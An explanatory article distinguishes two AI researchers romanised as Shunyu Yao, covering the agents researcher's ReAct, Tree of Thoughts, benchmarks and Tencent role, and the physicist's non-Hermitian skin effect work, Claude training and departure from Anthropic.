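# Two AI researchers named Shunyu Yao: the agents researcher (姚顺雨) and the physicist (姚顺宇)

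## Why two researchers appear under one name

Two Chinese AI researchers have names written as Shunyu Yao in Latin letters. 姚顺雨, the agents researcher, co-created ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two methods for getting AI systems to reason in steps before they act or answer. He worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat. 姚顺宇, the physicist, studied quantum systems at Stanford University before moving into AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He left Anthropic in September 2025, explained why in a public post, and now works on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind.

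Chinese readers can tell the two men apart from a headline, but readers of English usually cannot. The men's careers have been so similar that the details around the name often do not help.

### One sound, two characters

Both men have the surname 姚 (Yáo), and both given names begin with 顺 (shùn), meaning smooth or favourable. Only the last character differs. The agents researcher's is 雨, rain, and the physicist's is 宇, space or universe, the first half of 宇宙, the everyday Mandarin word for the universe. The two characters look quite different even to someone who reads no Chinese, because 雨 has four short strokes, like raindrops, inside a frame, and 宇 has a roof on top.

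The two names are written differently but sound exactly alike in Mandarin, however carefully the speaker pronounces them. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so yu can mean fish (鱼) with a rising tone (yú) or jade (玉) with a falling tone (yù). But 雨 and 宇 are both yǔ, with the third tone, which is low and dips. A Mandarin speaker who wants to be clear has to add an explanation, such as "yǔ as in rain".

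Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, records the sound of a name but not its characters. The two researchers' names differ only in the last character, 雨 (rain) or 宇 (universe), and both are written Yáo Shùnyǔ in full pinyin. English-language journals and newspapers nearly always drop the tone marks, which causes confusion between many other Chinese names, but keeping them would not distinguish these two. A reader who sees "Shunyu Yao" needs to know something else about the man to tell which character is meant.

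Transcripts of speech can lose even the usual spelling. The transcript of Latent Space's *Language Agents*, a September 2024 podcast interview with the agents researcher, labels his lines "Shunyu" but spells his name "Xun Yu" where a host greets him. Xun is a different Mandarin syllable from Shun, and a search for "Shunyu" would miss that greeting.

Name order depends on the publication, so it does not distinguish the two men either. Chinese puts the family name first and English puts it last, and both "Yao Shunyu" and "Shunyu Yao" are used for each man. The agents researcher is Shunyu Yao on the title page of his doctoral dissertation, Yao (2024), *Language Agents*, and Yao Shunyu in an English-language news report from Shenzhen by Yu (2026). The physicist heads his CV "Shunyu Yao". Tech Buzz China, a research site on Chinese AI, puts the surname first in its profiles of both men, *YAO Shunyu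 (姚顺雨)* (2026) for the agents researcher and *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) for the physicist. The site's editors added the "Stanford physics" tag. Physics reference lists shorten the name to "S. Yao", as the physicist does in his own list of publications.

Tencent's chief AI scientist also uses an English given name, which distinguishes him from the other Shunyu Yao. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) introduces him as "Vinces Yao Shunyu". But the papers he lists on his own site all give his name as just Shunyu Yao.

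The two names differ in Chinese characters, so writers in Chinese have to create the ambiguity deliberately. *投资人开始堵姚顺宇* (冯, 2026), an article about investors' interest in the physicist, uses characters for both men but switches to Latin letters in the one sentence that plays on the coincidence, which describes a "Yao Shunyu" at the forefront of AI on each side of the ocean.

### Two careers side by side

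Where a name is ambiguous, a reader would normally fall back on the biography. Here the biographies have the same outline.

| The agents researcher (姚顺雨) | The physicist (姚顺宇) |
|---|---|
| 2015: enters Tsinghua University, Beijing | 2015: enters Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| 2019: Princeton University, for a doctorate | 2019: Stanford University, for a doctorate |
| May 2024: thesis defence, Princeton | September 2024: University of California, Berkeley |
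| June or August 2024: joins OpenAI | 1 October 2024: joins Anthropic |
| September 2025: departure from OpenAI reported | 19 September 2025: resigns from Anthropic |
| December 2025: Tencent announces his appointment | 29 September 2025: joins Google DeepMind |

The physicist's dates are exact because he published them himself. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) gives the days he joined Anthropic, resigned and started at Google DeepMind. His CV covers the earlier years, including a postdoctoral post at Berkeley that began and ended in September 2024. The agents researcher's dates come partly from his own pages and partly from press profiles such as 深蓝财经's *28岁姚顺雨，坐在马化腾旁边* (2026), which places him at Tsinghua in 2015, Princeton in 2019, OpenAI in 2024 and Tencent in December 2025.

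Sources disagree about the month in which the agents researcher joined OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *姚顺雨正面回应为何选择加入腾讯* (2026), gives August 2024. A digest attached to the Caixin article gives June 2024, but it is unreliable. Caixin labels it as AI-generated, it misdates Tencent's announcement to December 2024, and it lists events up to June 2026 as past, although the article is from January 2026. Tech Buzz China gives both months on the same page, June in the career summary and August in the text below it.

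The agents researcher's own pages narrow down when he joined OpenAI but don't give the month. In February 2024, Yao (2024) still described himself on his Princeton page as a PhD student. Princeton University (2024) scheduled his thesis defence for 2 May. By August 2024, when Yao (2024) last updated his personal site, he was "a researcher at OpenAI". He could have started in June or August, so the available sources support only "mid-2024".

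Accounts also differ on when he left OpenAI. On 15 September 2025, KrASIA's *OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu joins Tencent* cited unnamed people as saying that Tencent had hired him, and reported that OpenAI had confirmed his departure. Tencent did not announce his appointment until 17 December. Some later accounts treat the departure and the announcement as one event, and 冯 says he left OpenAI at the end of 2025.

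The physicist resigned from Anthropic four days after the KrASIA item and posted about it in October. English-language readers could therefore have learned within weeks that a Shunyu Yao had left OpenAI and that a Shunyu Yao had left Anthropic, each after about a year. The sentence "Shunyu Yao, a Tsinghua graduate with an American doctorate, joined a leading AI company in 2024 and left in 2025" is true of both men.

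Adding a detail or two may not be enough to tell the men apart. Both have a connection to Google, where the physicist works now and where the agents researcher, as he told Latent Space, was an intern when his idea for ReAct began to work. Their ages don't help, since Yu gives 1998 as the agents researcher's year of birth while 冯 gives 1997 for both men. Both also left an employer for a rival. Their doctoral universities and first employers do distinguish them, provided the person describing them hasn't confused the two.

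Since the end of 2025 the two men's careers have been easier to tell apart, because one works for Tencent, a Chinese company, and the other for Google DeepMind in Silicon Valley. Both still held those jobs in November 2026. The agents researcher returned to Tsinghua that month to lecture as Tencent's chief AI scientist. The physicist denied a rumour that he had founded a company and said he still worked for Google DeepMind, according to the topic page *姚顺宇* on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

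### The Yao Class

Of the two, only the agents researcher attended Tsinghua's "Yao Class" (姚班), which profiles of him almost always mention. An English-speaking reader who knows that the physicist is also a Yao from Tsinghua could easily assume that he attended it too.

The class takes its name from Andrew Yao (姚期智), a computer scientist who shares the two researchers' surname. According to *姚期智*, his page at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (清华大学交叉信息研究院), he won the Turing Award in 2000 and moved from Princeton to Tsinghua in 2004. Keyword searches can confuse him with the two researchers, because he has a doctorate in physics and taught at Stanford and Princeton.

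Andrew Yao founded the class, officially the Tsinghua Xuetang Computer Science Experimental Class, in 2005. *海淀最值钱的“土特产”* (2026), published in the magazine Phoenix Weekly (凤凰周刊), describes an undergraduate programme that draws mostly on students near the top of their province in the university entrance examination and on gold medallists from academic competitions. Students study computer science, AI and quantum information, with all core courses in English. Nearly 840 people have graduated in two decades, and many hold senior posts at AI companies in China and the United States, so journalists treat the class as a credential in its own right.

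The agents researcher entered Tsinghua's Yao Class in 2015. In a 2019 talk, shortly before he left for Princeton, he joked that he had chosen it because Tsinghua's rival, Peking University, had no class with his surname. The physicist shares the surname but studied in a different Tsinghua department.

The physicist was at Tsinghua in the same four years as the agents researcher, but he studied physics. His CV describes his course as the "fundamental science experimental class", so "a graduate of one of Tsinghua's experimental classes" could describe either man, but only the agents researcher was in the "Yao Class". A profile of a Yao Class graduate who worked at Anthropic therefore mixes up details of the two men.

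### The terms of their work

The two men came to AI from different fields, but the same four terms appear in almost everything written about either of them.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained to predict text. They estimate what is likely to come next given the words so far, and they write by repeating that step.

A language agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and to respond to the results. It reasons in words about what to do next. In the slides for his thesis defence, *Language Agents*, the agents researcher contrasts this with two older ways to build an agent. Experts could write its rules by hand, which might take millions of lines, or the agent could learn by trial and error over millions of rounds of training.

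Reinforcement learning is the modern form of that trial and error. A model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually a single number. In the interview with Latent Space, the agents researcher contrasted this with ordinary life, where a boss explains what an employee should have done better instead of giving them a score of 29.

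A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench, which the agents researcher helped create, a model writes repairs for real problems reported in software projects, and tests check whether the repairs work.

Research topic is only a rough guide to which Shunyu Yao is meant. The agents researcher wrote his dissertation on language agents, and the physicist describes his research at Anthropic on his personal site as centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. But the physicist also lists "agentic coding" and tool use among his contributions to Claude, and the agents researcher spent the first two years of his doctorate on text adventure games, a small field in which reinforcement learning was the standard method. A line about a Shunyu Yao who "trains AI agents with reinforcement learning" could refer to either.

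The two differ more sharply in how their AI work reached the public. The agents researcher became known through publicly available papers, many of which supply code or test tasks for others to use. The physicist's CV lists fourteen journal articles, all in physics. His work at Anthropic went into the Claude models, and he explained in his departure post that the people who do core research at AI companies no longer write papers about it.

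## The agents researcher: ReAct, "The Second Half" and Tencent

The agents researcher became known first for methods that get language models to act, and then for benchmarks that measure how well they do it. In 2025 he argued that measuring models had become more important than developing new methods. He now leads the development of a large language model at Tencent.

### ReAct

In 2022, researchers had two separate ways to get better results from a language model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but it relied only on what it had learned in training and could reason correctly from an invented fact. Other systems let a model take actions, such as searching the web, without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two, and its name is short for "reason" and "act". The agents researcher is the first of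 the paper's seven authors, who came from Princeton and Google.

At each step, an agent chooses from a set of possible actions, A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the agent can also choose to write something. ReAct calls this kind of action a thought. A thought is added to the text that the model reads before its next step, where it can serve as a plan or a reminder. It doesn't change the outside world or bring back new information.

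The authors wrote a few examples by hand to show the model what to do. One asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The agent has three commands for using Wikipedia: "search" opens a page and returns its first five sentences, "lookup" finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. The example goes through five rounds:

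1. The agent plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation. It searches for "Colorado orogeny" and gets a sentence that doesn't mention an eastern sector.
2. It decides to look up "eastern sector" on the same page, and learns that this part extends into the High Plains.
3. It searches for "High Plains", but Wikipedia replies that the name can mean either of two regions.
4. It decides that it needs the American one, searches again, and reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
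5. It concludes that this range answers the question, and submits it.

Yao and colleagues tested the method mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with mixed results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, ReAct got 27.4% right and chain-of-thought got 29.4%. On Fever, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct got 60.9% and chain-of-thought got 56.3%.

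Yao and his co-authors then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and it sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The best HotpotQA score from prompting, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods. If ReAct ran out of steps, the system took the most common answer from 21 chain-of-thought attempts.

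ReAct had a clearer advantage on tasks that need long sequences of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The average over six ReAct prompts was 57%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that the agents researcher had helped build, ReAct bought a suitable product in 40% of attempts, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

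*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains in games like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not to mixing reasoning with action. In its experiments, changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This seriously challenges the ReAct paper's explanation of its ALFWorld results. It matters less for the Wikipedia tasks, where the agent could look up facts that a model working from memory might not have.

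ReAct's basic loop has stayed in use longer than its original prompts. In his *Research Statement*, written no earlier than November 2023, Yao called ReAct the most widespread method for language agents and the core of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. By mid-2024 most leading models had "function calling", a built-in way to issue commands to other software, and Yao used it as the main method in his own experiments. Researchers in other fields still use ReAct as a general design, as in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which is about 3D printing.

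### Tree of Thoughts

ReAct follows one line of reasoning, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model explore several lines at once and drop the unpromising ones. The agents researcher is again the first of seven authors.

Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player could begin with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

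Tree of Thoughts treats each of those equations as one step. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposes several possible first equations. It rates each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The program keeps the best five and repeats the process from each.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%. Tree of Thoughts solved 74%, or 45% when it kept only one option at each step. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed by the end of the first equation.

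Part of the gain came from trying more possibilities. Chain-of-thought's score rose to 49% when it had 100 attempts at each game and a game counted as solved if any attempt worked. That is still well below 74%, so choosing which steps to pursue helped too.

The method also depended on a capable model and a suitable problem. It solved only 19% of the games with the weaker GPT-3.5. It raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems the model already handled well. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that the search takes more computation than ordinary prompting and may be unnecessary for tasks a model already does well.

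Tree of Thoughts is now a starting point for research on methods for organising a model's reasoning. For example, *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) offers a general system for building these methods, and reimplements Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24 as one of its cases.

### SWE-bench and tau-bench

Profiles tend to give the agents researcher sole credit for joint work. The 2024 Innovators Under 35 award profile, *Shunyu Yao*, credits him with introducing ReAct and doesn't mention his co-authors. He was at least the first author of that paper, but sole credit for SWE-bench would be plainly wrong.

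*SWE-bench* (2023) has seven authors. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang are equal first authors, and the agents researcher is fourth. The benchmark consists of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives a report or request along with the project's code, and its score is the percentage of problems for which its change passes the project's tests. For each problem, at least one of these tests failed before the human programmers' fix and passed after it.

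The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. The benchmark was useful partly because it was hard and its tests made a correct answer easy to recognise.

The agents researcher had a larger part in tau-bench, which he worked on as an intern at Sierra, an AI company. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) lists him first of four authors. The benchmark tests whether an agent can deal with a customer while following a company's rules. A language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle or change a flight. The agent has to ask for missing details, consult the policy and make the right changes to a database. A program then checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

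An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail the next time, so the paper introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

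Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials. Its pass^1 is 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, and its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises as k increases. That suits programming, where a programmer can throw away bad answers, but not customer service, where a single failure can wrongly cancel someone's flight.

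GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was only about 25%.

Tau-bench now also covers technical support for mobile phones. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some tau-bench tasks are impossible or have more than one valid outcome, even after revisions. It also criticises the benchmark's method of combining scores for making some models look better than they are.

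### "The Second Half"

In April 2025, while at OpenAI, the agents researcher published *The Second Half*, an essay arguing that AI research had reached half-time. In the first half, researchers competed to invent better methods, and benchmarks were secondary. He points out that *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main translation benchmark had about 1,300.

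He thinks this period is ending because researchers have found a recipe that works on a wide range of problems. The recipe is to train on huge amounts of text, scale up data and computing power, and combine reasoning with acting, which he had worked on in ReAct.

His explanation starts from reinforcement learning, which depends on an algorithm, an environment to learn in, and "priors", meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms for decades, but he came to believe that they had this backwards and that priors mattered most. One of his early agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-2, needed millions of training steps to improve at a single text game and could not transfer what it learned to another. People can play a new game reasonably well straight away, he decided, because they can think before they act.

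In classical theory, letting an agent think should make learning harder. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. Allowing thoughts is like adding an infinite number of empty boxes, which should make the money impossible to find. He argues that a model trained on human language has seen those boxes before, and that opening them helps it choose the right one. He admits he can't fully explain why this works, so his argument is better read as an intuition than as a proof.

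The recipe makes specialised methods less worth developing, he argues. Such a method might improve a score by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30% without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks don't help for long, because models built with the recipe soon solve them too. He therefore expects that choosing what to train AI to do, and how to measure its progress, will matter more than inventing new training methods.

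He also notes that AI has beaten champions at chess and Go and done well in difficult examinations, yet "the world hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP". He calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem in AI. He suggests that the cause may simply be that evaluations differ from real work in basic ways, and he names two habits that researchers should question.

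The first habit is to give an agent a task and leave it to finish alone. Real customers answer questions and change their minds along the way, and Yao cites tau-bench as one attempt to include this. The second habit is to test each task independently and average the results. A software engineer gets better as she learns her way around a project, but an agent tested this way starts afresh each time. Tau-bench includes interaction with a customer but still runs every attempt independently, even repeated attempts at the same task.

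His prediction about benchmarks has held up well. In November 2026, Tencent's model team described SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that scores were too high to separate the best models. Three years earlier, Claude 2 had solved fewer than 2% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* gives another example, in which Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of handling very long texts, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

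The best objection came from a pseudonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, in the thread *The Second Half* (2025). The commenter argued that reinforcement learning did not yet fully "work", because models could write a small program, but as it grew they missed details and made new mistakes while trying to fix old ones. If so, useful AI needed more reliable models as well as better tests. The agents researcher did not reply in the thread.

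Progress on SWE-bench has weakened the part of this objection about large programs. The point about reliability is stronger, and he has partly accepted it. Tau-bench had already shown how inconsistent agents were, and in June 2026 he said that getting simple tasks right the first time was becoming even more important. But the objection counts more against his claim that the recipe already works than against his case for better evaluation, because reliability has to be measured before anyone can tell whether it has improved.

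### From OpenAI to Tencent

He has published much less about his work at OpenAI. Dowson Tong, the Tencent executive who interviewed him on stage in June 2026, said Yao had been involved in Operator and Deep Research, according to the transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). Operator was an agent that used a web browser, and Deep Research searches the web and writes reports. Tong did not say which parts were Yao's.

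Tencent confirmed in December 2025 the earlier reports that it had hired him. By June 2026 he was also head of the company's Hunyuan language model and its AI infrastructure.

In the June interview he gave two main reasons for choosing Tencent. He said its many products supply good problems to solve and information about what users are doing, but that its culture of honesty and trust mattered more. The transcript is a machine translation with some obvious errors, such as dating his 2024 thesis to 2019, so its exact wording is less reliable than its general meaning.

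His account of his work at Tencent follows the essay closely. He described the algorithms as the relatively simple part of building a large model. His team had rebuilt its training systems and made major changes to its data and evaluations. He complained that people in China love to game leaderboards, the public rankings of benchmark scores, and said evaluations should come from real products.

Yao explained that benchmark questions are usually long, precise and complete, while real users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Tencent released Hy3 Preview, the first major Hunyuan model after he joined, partly to find basic faults that leaderboards had missed. He had also sent some of his team's strongest engineers to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, before the team's own base model was ready. Many engineers did not understand the decision, but he believed it built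 trust between the model and product teams.

Tencent released its next model, Hy4, in November 2026. In a Q&A on Reddit on 21 November, users asked why the company had not published scores on common benchmarks such as SWE-bench. The Hunyuan team, including the agents researcher, answered that those scores were saturated and that it did not deliberately pursue leaderboards, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). The team relied on better training data and a varied set of internal evaluations.

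This is only partly the change that "The Second Half" called for. The team still published results on newer and harder benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam, and the essay had attributed replacing an old exam with a harder one to inertia. The internal evaluations may be closer to what Yao had in mind, but outsiders can't check them, and leaving out familiar benchmarks makes Hy4 harder to compare with its rivals.

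The team said that Hy4 sometimes reasons for too long before answering, and that this "overthinking" was the hardest behaviour to fix in the later stages of training. It also said that the model's creative writing needed work. Hy4 has around 700 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it smaller than some Chinese competitors, and the team expects its successor to be much larger.

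### His views on AGI, China and risk

The agents researcher mainly describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as a long project. In June 2026 he said that the most important task in the second half was to build a lasting organisation in China to pursue AGI. It would have to balance solid model training, useful products and exploratory research.

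He rejected the idea, which he associated with Silicon Valley, that AI will take everyone's job within a year or two. He compared the state of AI to that of personal computers in the 1970s and expected many kinds of product to emerge. Deng (2026), in *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*, quotes him as saying that a future in which ChatGPT and Claude Code were the only super apps would be "a very bleak world". He was answering a question about whether Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a reason to stress that the competition was still at an early stage. He also argued that as models improve, the advantage goes to whoever has the best information to give them, a point he said he had made earlier at the AGI-Next conference.

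He thinks China leads the world in reducing the cost of running models, and that a small model that is very reliable on most tasks could be especially valuable there. But he said China does too little frontier research, and that he wanted to bring more of it to Tencent.

He has said little in public about AI safety. His fullest statement is a paragraph in the *Research Statement*, where he warns that language agents could delete files or attack servers. He proposed studying how such systems fail, developing defences against specific threats, and working with experts in ethics, law and policy. He also suggested controlling risk by defining which actions an agent can take. The ReAct agents had simple limits of this kind, since they could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and could not spend real money in WebShop. In the June 2026 interview he mentioned safe deployment only briefly, as one of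 four directions for future research listed in his thesis.

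## The physicist: quantum systems, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outsiders know the physicist's AI work mainly from his own website, a blog post and one very long interview.

### The skin effect

His best-known result dates from his undergraduate years at Tsinghua. In *Edge states and topological invariants of non-Hermitian systems* (2018), Yao, the first author, and his teacher Zhong Wang explained why a standard way of predicting what happens at the edge of a material can fail when the material exchanges energy or particles with its surroundings.

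Physicists describe how a quantum system changes over time with a matrix, or grid of numbers, called the Hamiltonian. For an isolated system this matrix is Hermitian, which means that swapping its rows and columns and reversing the sign of the imaginary part of every entry leaves it unchanged. The system's energies are then real numbers, and the total probability of finding a particle somewhere stays at 100%. But few real systems are isolated. Light gains energy in a laser, for example, and loses it in an absorbing material. Physicists can describe such gains and losses with a non-Hermitian Hamiltonian.

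Yao and Wang studied a chain of cells, each with a site A on the left and a site B on the right. A particle can hop between cells with strength t₂ in either direction. Inside a cell, it hops left with strength t₁ + γ/2 and right with strength t₁ − γ/2, so γ is the difference between the two. The particle's possible states are waves that spread all the way round if the chain is joined into a ring, but pile up at the left if the chain has ends, because the leftward hops are stronger.

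To show this, they rescaled the waves, dividing their height by a further factor of r at each step from an A site to the B site beside it, where

r = √|(t₁ − γ/2) / (t₁ + γ/2)|.

When t₁ is larger than γ/2, this rescaling makes the leftward and rightward hops equal. The rescaled chain is an ordinary Hermitian one, with waves spread along its length. Undoing the rescaling multiplies those waves by another factor of r at each cell to the right, so if r is less than 1 they all shrink towards the right, which is the non-Hermitian skin effect. The rescaling fails on a ring because the factors don't match where the ends join.

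In one of their examples, t₁ is 1 and γ is 4/3, so leftward hops inside a cell are five times as strong as rightward ones, and r ≈ 0.45. The chance of finding the particle is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so, ignoring the wave's own ripples, that chance falls fivefold from each cell to the next. After five cells, it is about 1/3,000 of its starting value.

The effect matters because physicists usually do their calculations for a ring, which is simpler, and use the results to predict whether an open chain has special states at its ends. This link between interior and edge is called the bulk-boundary correspondence, and it works well for Hermitian systems. It had already appeared to fail for a non-Hermitian chain in other researchers' computer calculations, and it was unclear whether any general rule could replace it.

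With t₂ = 1 and γ = 4/3, the ring calculation allows the number of end states to change only at t₁ ≈ 0.33 and 1.67, taking positive values of t₁. But when Yao and Wang computed the states of a 40-cell open chain, its two zero-energy end states disappeared at about 1.20. The rescaled chain explains why. An ordinary chain of this kind loses its end states when its two types of hop become equally strong, which here happens at

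t₁ = √(t₂² + (γ/2)²) ≈ 1.20.

At 0.33, one of the two states only moves from one end of the chain to the other. Yao and Wang then built the factor r into the usual calculation from the start and got a whole number that correctly predicts the number of end states. Their method also worked when they added a third kind of hop, even though different waves then shrink at different rates.

In *Let Me Go a Little Crazy!* (2026), a four-hour interview in Chinese with the host Xiaojun, Yao described how the work began. His hand calculations assumed a ring, but his computer calculations used open edges, and the results disagreed. He said the experience taught him not to trust pure theory too much. The interview's English subtitles are machine-made, so they convey his meaning more reliably than his exact words.

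The skin effect has since become a subfield. Yao and Wang returned to it with Fei Song in *Non-Hermitian skin effect and chiral damping in open quantum systems* (2019). By 2022 the subfield had a review article, *A review on non-Hermitian skin effect*, which cites studies of ultracold atoms and photonic crystals. The original paper has about 1,000 citations, according to Tech Buzz China, and physicists still cite it, as in *Non-Hermitian Edge State Endocytosis* (2026).

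At Stanford he changed fields and worked on quantum chaos and black holes under Douglas Stanford and Stephen Shenker. In classical chaos, a tiny disturbance grows exponentially, as in the butterfly effect. In an isolated quantum system, the equations keep two nearly identical states nearly identical overall, but Yao explained that the growth still appears in local measurements, meaning what an observer can measure in one small part of the system. On his site he mentions his work on "scramblon theory", which describes how a disturbance spreads through such a system. He told Xiaojun that his doctoral papers were respectable but had almost no effect on the world.

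### Training Claude

On his site, Yao lists five contributions at Anthropic. Two are reinforcement learning (RL) for coding and tool use, for Claude 3.7, and "RL numerics control and basic algorithm design", for the Claude 4 family. The other three, which he does not link to particular models, are a new generation of RL algorithm, research on the settings that govern RL training, and research on how supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, affects RL.

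He said in the interview that coding suits reinforcement learning because tests can show clearly whether a program works, and because GitHub, a site where programmers share code, holds decades of good material for building practice tasks. His team had ten or eleven people when he joined, and they knew roughly what they wanted to do but not how to do it. The research for Claude 3.7 took two or three months, and the training took about two more.

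He also described a problem that may explain what "numerics control" means. In large-scale reinforcement learning, some machines generate a model's attempts at a task, while others use the scores for those attempts to update the model. Small differences in arithmetic can make the two groups calculate different probabilities for the same text. The first group may also be running a slightly older version of the model. If these mismatches grow too large, training can become unstable.

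Yao said this is why copying another company's tricks can mislead. A company with large mismatches needs an algorithm that mainly keeps training stable, while one with small mismatches can concentrate on making the model better. He said his algorithm work on Claude 3.7 was mostly about stability, but he gave no details of Anthropic's method because of his confidentiality agreement.

Some journalists give him much more credit than he claims. 冯 writes that he was responsible for the framework of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the basic reinforcement learning theory behind Claude 4. Yao told Xiaojun that he had done nothing important on Claude 3.7 and that the improvements to its algorithms were a group effort. He may be too modest, but Anthropic's core researchers do not publish this work, so there is no list of authors to check. The evidence shows only that he contributed to these models.

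### The departure post

Yao began his post of 6 October 2025 with his reasons for leaving physics. He wanted a field with more opportunities for young people. He wrote that theoretical physics was excellent training, but that it had been short of new experiments for years, which made it hard to judge whether a theory mattered or to settle disagreements. He also considered quantum computing, but thought its main obstacle was building the machines, and he chose AI instead.

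He compared AI research to the study of heat in the 17th century. People did not know what heat was, but they still found useful laws through careful experiments, such as Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature. Such laws later helped engineers develop heat engines. He sees "scaling laws" similarly. These are measured patterns in how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and adjustable numbers. He cited phlogiston as an old mistaken belief about heat. It was really a theory of burning, but this doesn't affect his argument.

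The comparison describes well how AI companies make progress without a full theory, but it is less reassuring about whether they understand their models. A scaling law can forecast how well a model will predict text on average, but not what it will do in a particular situation. Yao accepted much of this in the interview, saying that researchers could trace behaviour to individual artificial neurons only in small, simple networks.

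In the post, he still considered Anthropic one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He had enjoyed seeing his research improve a leading model almost immediately. His later comments to Xiaojun make this less useful as career advice. He said Anthropic had many physicists largely because its founders included physicists who hired people they knew, and that after he joined, the company hired very few people without an AI background.

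He attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that he said had called China an "adversarial nation". He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description, though he gave no evidence for this. Still, he did not see how he could stay. He called the other 60% "more complicated" and said he couldn't explain most of it because it involved internal information.

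He added that Anthropic had been his only AI job and that he didn't want one company to shape everything he knew. He also said that core researchers no longer write papers, which makes working at another company one of the few ways to learn how it does things.

### What Anthropic said about China

The announcement was Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated 4 September. Its exact phrase is "adversarial nations like China". Anthropic already barred customers in China, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) lists Russia, North Korea and Iran among the other excluded countries. The new rule extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in these countries, wherever those companies operate.

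Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who work there want. A foreign subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build something that ended up helping China's military. It could also train another model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic also said it would keep campaigning for export controls. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was already publicly calling for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

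In his post, Yao objected to what Anthropic said about China, but did not address this security case or discuss the ownership rule. The argument about legal pressure on companies would work just as well without calling a whole country an adversary. He agrees with part of the concern about distillation. In the interview he said that simply training a model on large amounts of Claude's output was bad business ethics and showed that a company did not know what it wanted to build. He found subtler uses of other companies' models, such as having them grade a new model's answers, technically interesting but commercially a grey area.

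He had probably started thinking about leaving before the announcement. He resigned on 19 September, 15 days after it appeared, and told Xiaojun he had been considering the move for a little over a month. His post also refers to "statements" in the plural, so the announcement may have confirmed a decision he was already close to making.

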